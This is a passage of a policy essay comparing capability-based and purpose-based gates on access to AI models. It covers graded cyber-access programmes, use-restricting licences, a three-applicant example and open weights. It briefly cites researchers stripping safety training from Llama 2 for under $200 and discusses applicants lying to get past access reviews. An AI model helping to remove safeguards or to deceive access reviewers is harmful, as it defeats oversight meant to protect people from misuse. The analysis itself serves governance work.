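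Face recognition seems to need a stricter rule than the one for drugs. A doctor who prescribes off-label is supposed to be acting for the patient, who can refuse the drug. People who walk past a police camera didn't ask for it and may not be the ones it is meant to help.

Off-label use is a much bigger problem for general-purpose models. If a developer defined the intended use as "analysing documents", using the model to monitor protest organisers would be on-label. Listing only the uses the developer had tested would make most of what people now do with the model off-label, including much that is harmless and useful.

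The proposal partly solves this by regulating the finished product rather than its software components. A company that built a protest-monitoring service on a language model would need approval for the service, while the model's developer would only have to supply adequate information about the model. But a police analyst can now ask the model directly for help monitoring a protest, so there is no finished product for the office to approve.

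It is also unclear how far the office would question purposes. Learned-Miller and colleagues want threats to civil rights to count as risks and people from the affected communities to scrutinise such cases. But the questions they suggest for an individual deployment concern local laws, language support and data security. A police force could answer these well and still use the system to look for people it should leave alone.

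Congress hasn't created the office, so the evidence for this design comes from medicine, where regulators mostly ask whether a product is safe and effective for the person who takes it. Their success at this is weak evidence that they could judge a use meant to work against the person it is applied to.

### Graded access to one model

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Fable, the version for general use, has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos goes to applicants whom Anthropic has vetted.

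The split exists because attackers and security teams can use the same skill, attackers to exploit a flaw and security teams to repair it. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work for this reason, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. The table lists the requirements as of early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

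| Level | Work it allows | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Verified identity, a description of the work, basic security controls | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Stronger controls, plus proof of testing experience, such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report | Two weeks |
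| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | None |

These criteria examine purpose in a limited way. At the lowest level, Anthropic relies largely on identity and the applicant's own account of the work. At the higher levels, it wants evidence that the applicant tests systems for a living. Internal and government testing teams must also confirm that somebody with authority over a system approves each test in advance.

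Requiring the system owner's permission is a good substitute for judging motives, because that permission is the main difference between a security test and a break-in. People under surveillance, such as protesters on a watchlist, don't give permission, so a reviewer has to judge the reasons for the monitoring to decide whether it is acceptable.

In October, Anthropic also published reasons an organisation might not get access. One was that the organisation mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who Anthropic thought were more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. Another was a legal environment in which a government could compel access (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), October version). The December version leaves out this list, so applicants now know less about why they might be refused.

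OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for authorised attacks. In April 2026 the company said it used objective criteria, including strong identity checks, to decide who gets more advanced capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By November its published factors included the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI limits approved users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. As with Anthropic, the programme considers only purposes within cybersecurity.

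There is decent evidence that these levels change what a model will do. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, with the safeguards set for different users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the ordinary version was blocked at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. The model completed four attempts with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. OpenAI found a similar difference. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red users, answered 95 per cent of advanced cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 per cent in its Blue version and 1.5 per cent for ordinary users (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

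Defenders have also benefited. Help Net Security reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for vetted organisations, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Some of those flaws would presumably have been found without the models. None of these figures measures how often dishonest applicants gain access, which is what we most want to know about an entry check.

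A refusal has fairly minor consequences for applicants, who keep access to the ordinary model and any lower level they qualified for, and can apply to Anthropic again after seven days. The chance to reapply helps an honest applicant who uploaded the wrong certificate, but it also gives a dishonest one another attempt.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose moving such decisions from developers to public bodies. Access would have three tiers: one for learning, one for research and development, and one for the most capable systems. A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose. It would be placed in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a harmless purpose couldn't lower the tier of a dangerous model.

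This would combine capability testing with review of purpose more systematically than the companies do, but it is only a proposal. Its list of high-consequence fields includes biological design, aviation and financial markets, but still omits policing and surveillance.

### Licences with behavioural conditions

Responsible AI Licenses let a developer publish a model for anyone to download while forbidding certain uses. For example, the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, forbids using the model to produce information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as a prediction from someone's writing that they will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on a modified version must also pass on the restrictions.

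The conditions address purpose directly, and they still apply when the model reaches users the developer has never heard of. They are also crude, because a detective who wanted an image for a missing-person appeal might break the same clause as one who was profiling protesters, and only the copyright holder can grant an exception.

No one reviews a user before the download. If the developer later learns of a breach, it can terminate the licence and sue, but it can't take back the file. By the end of 2023, researchers who promote these licences counted about 40,000 software and model repositories using them. That is impressive adoption, although adding a licence to a repository takes almost no effort, and the count doesn't show how many users changed their plans because of one.

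### Three applicants for the same model

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at both cyber operations and data analysis. Its cyber ability has crossed a capability threshold. There is no threshold for data analysis, as is usual in frontier safety frameworks. Three customers want to use it:

- A hospital wants to examine malware found on its network and check for ways in.
- A police force wants to combine public posts and event pages to identify the organisers of lawful protests and the people they associate with.
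- A contractor wants full cyber access for "security research" on behalf of a client it doesn't name.

With a capability-only gate, the developer assesses the model without considering these differences. Because the model is over the cyber threshold, the developer adds safeguards and gives everyone the same version.

| Applicant | Capability-only gate | Gate that also reviews purpose |
|---|---|---|
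| Hospital | Ordinary version, with much of its security work blocked | Fewer cyber blocks, for its own network only |
| Police force | Ordinary version, which can do everything it wants | Refused for this purpose |
| Contractor | Ordinary version | Ordinary version until it names the client and the systems |

The capability-only gate hinders the hospital, whose work happens to resemble an attack, and helps the police force, whose work doesn't, when it should do the opposite. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this. If the model had fallen just below the threshold, the hospital would have got what it needed, but so would the contractor and the police. If the developer had withheld the model altogether, both the hospital and the police would have had to look elsewhere.

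Today's graded access programmes would solve the hospital's problem but would not stop the police force, which needs no cyber functions and so would never have to apply. Anthropic's acceptable-use policy forbids this kind of tracking, but the company would have to notice it after the work had begun. If the force did apply for cyber access, an identity check would confirm that it was a real police force but would not examine what it planned to do.

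To refuse a police request to find the organisers of a lawful protest, a reviewer needs a rule, such as the EU's list of permitted searches, under which organising one isn't a reason to look for somebody. If the police returned with a judge's authorisation to investigate one organiser suspected of planning arson, the reviewer might well approve an analysis limited to that person. Capability testing alone can't distinguish the two requests, because the model needs the same skills for both.

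The contractor is the hardest case. Plenty of honest security firms have promised their clients confidentiality, so a vague purpose isn't proof of a bad one. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the contractor is honest. Granting access is then worthwhile on average only if the harm a dishonest contractor would do is less than 19 times the benefit an honest one would bring. Malware analysis may well meet that condition, but tools for attacking a power grid surely don't.

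Capability tests help to estimate how much harm a model could do, and checks on the applicant help to estimate how likely that harm is. When a model can do more damage, the reviewer should need more confidence in the applicant before approving the application.

But the sum doesn't work for the police force, which could be completely honest. As with the protest watchlist, the harm comes from the plan succeeding, so checking documents wouldn't help.

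### False purposes, slow answers and reviewers' competence

The obvious way to defeat a review of purpose is to lie. The police force could describe its project as "public safety research", or hire the contractor to do the work under that description. Anthropic prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but this rule will mostly catch people who disclose their intent.

Reviewers can reduce the benefit of lying by approving a specific use. A hospital with permission to scan only its own network gains little by lying about its motives, because a scan of someone else's network would appear in the records that Anthropic normally requires customers to let it keep. Permission for "research" sets no comparable limit to check against those records. Anthropic also requires separate approval before a security firm uses its cyber access for customers. In an approved managed service, the customer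 receives only finished work and never prompts the model. A similar rule for data analysis would require contractors to name their clients.

False statements are of some use to an investigator later, because whoever made them can't claim a misunderstanding, but they do little for a protester whose name is already in a police file.

Delay can also do harm, since a hospital in the middle of a ransomware attack can't wait two weeks for access. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. By December, the target for Defense Access was two days, but Red Team reviews were taking more than two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic reduces the harm by granting a lower level of access while it considers a higher one, which seems sensible for any design of this kind.

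Reviewing data analysis would create a much longer queue. Millions of people, including sociologists and marketing staff, use models to sort posts, and it would be absurd to ask each of them to justify it. It would be more practical to require review only for customers with special power over other people, such as police forces and immigration authorities, and for contractors working for them. OpenAI's approval requirement for national security and police work is already based on who the customer is.

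Reviewers also need the right expertise. A security engineer can tell from a penetration test report whether the applicant knows the job, but that training doesn't help the engineer decide whether monitoring a protest group is proportionate. Learned-Miller and colleagues recommend an office with enough knowledge of face recognition to judge whether a system is safe and effective. For the police application, the office would also need people who understood policing and human rights and could overrule the engineers.

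### Power in the reviewer's hands

Whoever reviews purposes can use the position to favour friends or punish critics. When the US government allowed Mythos 5 back in June 2026, more than 100 American organisations got access, according to Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models*. Legal experts and advocacy groups complained that nobody outside knew the criteria. OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but didn't think the government should choose who gets access.

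Altman has a point, but leaving the choice to companies gives them the power instead. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Under its programme guide, rejected applicants can reapply but aren't offered an independent appeal. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation for Specialized Access, so a foreign electricity company might have to satisfy both.

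A government reviewer would have the same conflict of interest as the Home Office officials who authorise their own department's cameras. If the interior minister wanted the protest organisers' names, a reviewer who reported to that minister might formally review the purpose of every application, yet approve the force's and refuse one from a civil liberties group that wanted to study police databases.

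It would be safer to split the decision between a legislature and a body independent of both the seller and the applicant. The legislature could set the permitted purposes in public, and the independent body could apply them, give reasons and publish its refusals. Applicants could appeal, and so could people whom an approved use would affect, though they might not find out about it. This would be slower than letting a company decide, and a legislature can choose bad purposes, but outsiders could at least see which rule had produced a decision.

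### Models whose weights are public

If the model's weights were public, none of the three applicants would have to apply. The hospital might be better off, since it would avoid the paperwork and could run the model privately on its own computers.

Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, a model with published weights. They also argue that a developer can learn little about such altered copies from evaluating the original. They would accept publishing the weights of less capable models, in some cases under licences that restrict use, but not those of the most capable models.

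That policy makes sense for cyberattacks, where the strongest model may be able to do things that weaker ones can't. It would do much less to stop the police force, because sorting posts and listing organisers probably doesn't require the best model. An older one that anyone can download may be good enough, and then only a law that binds the police force would be likely to stop it.
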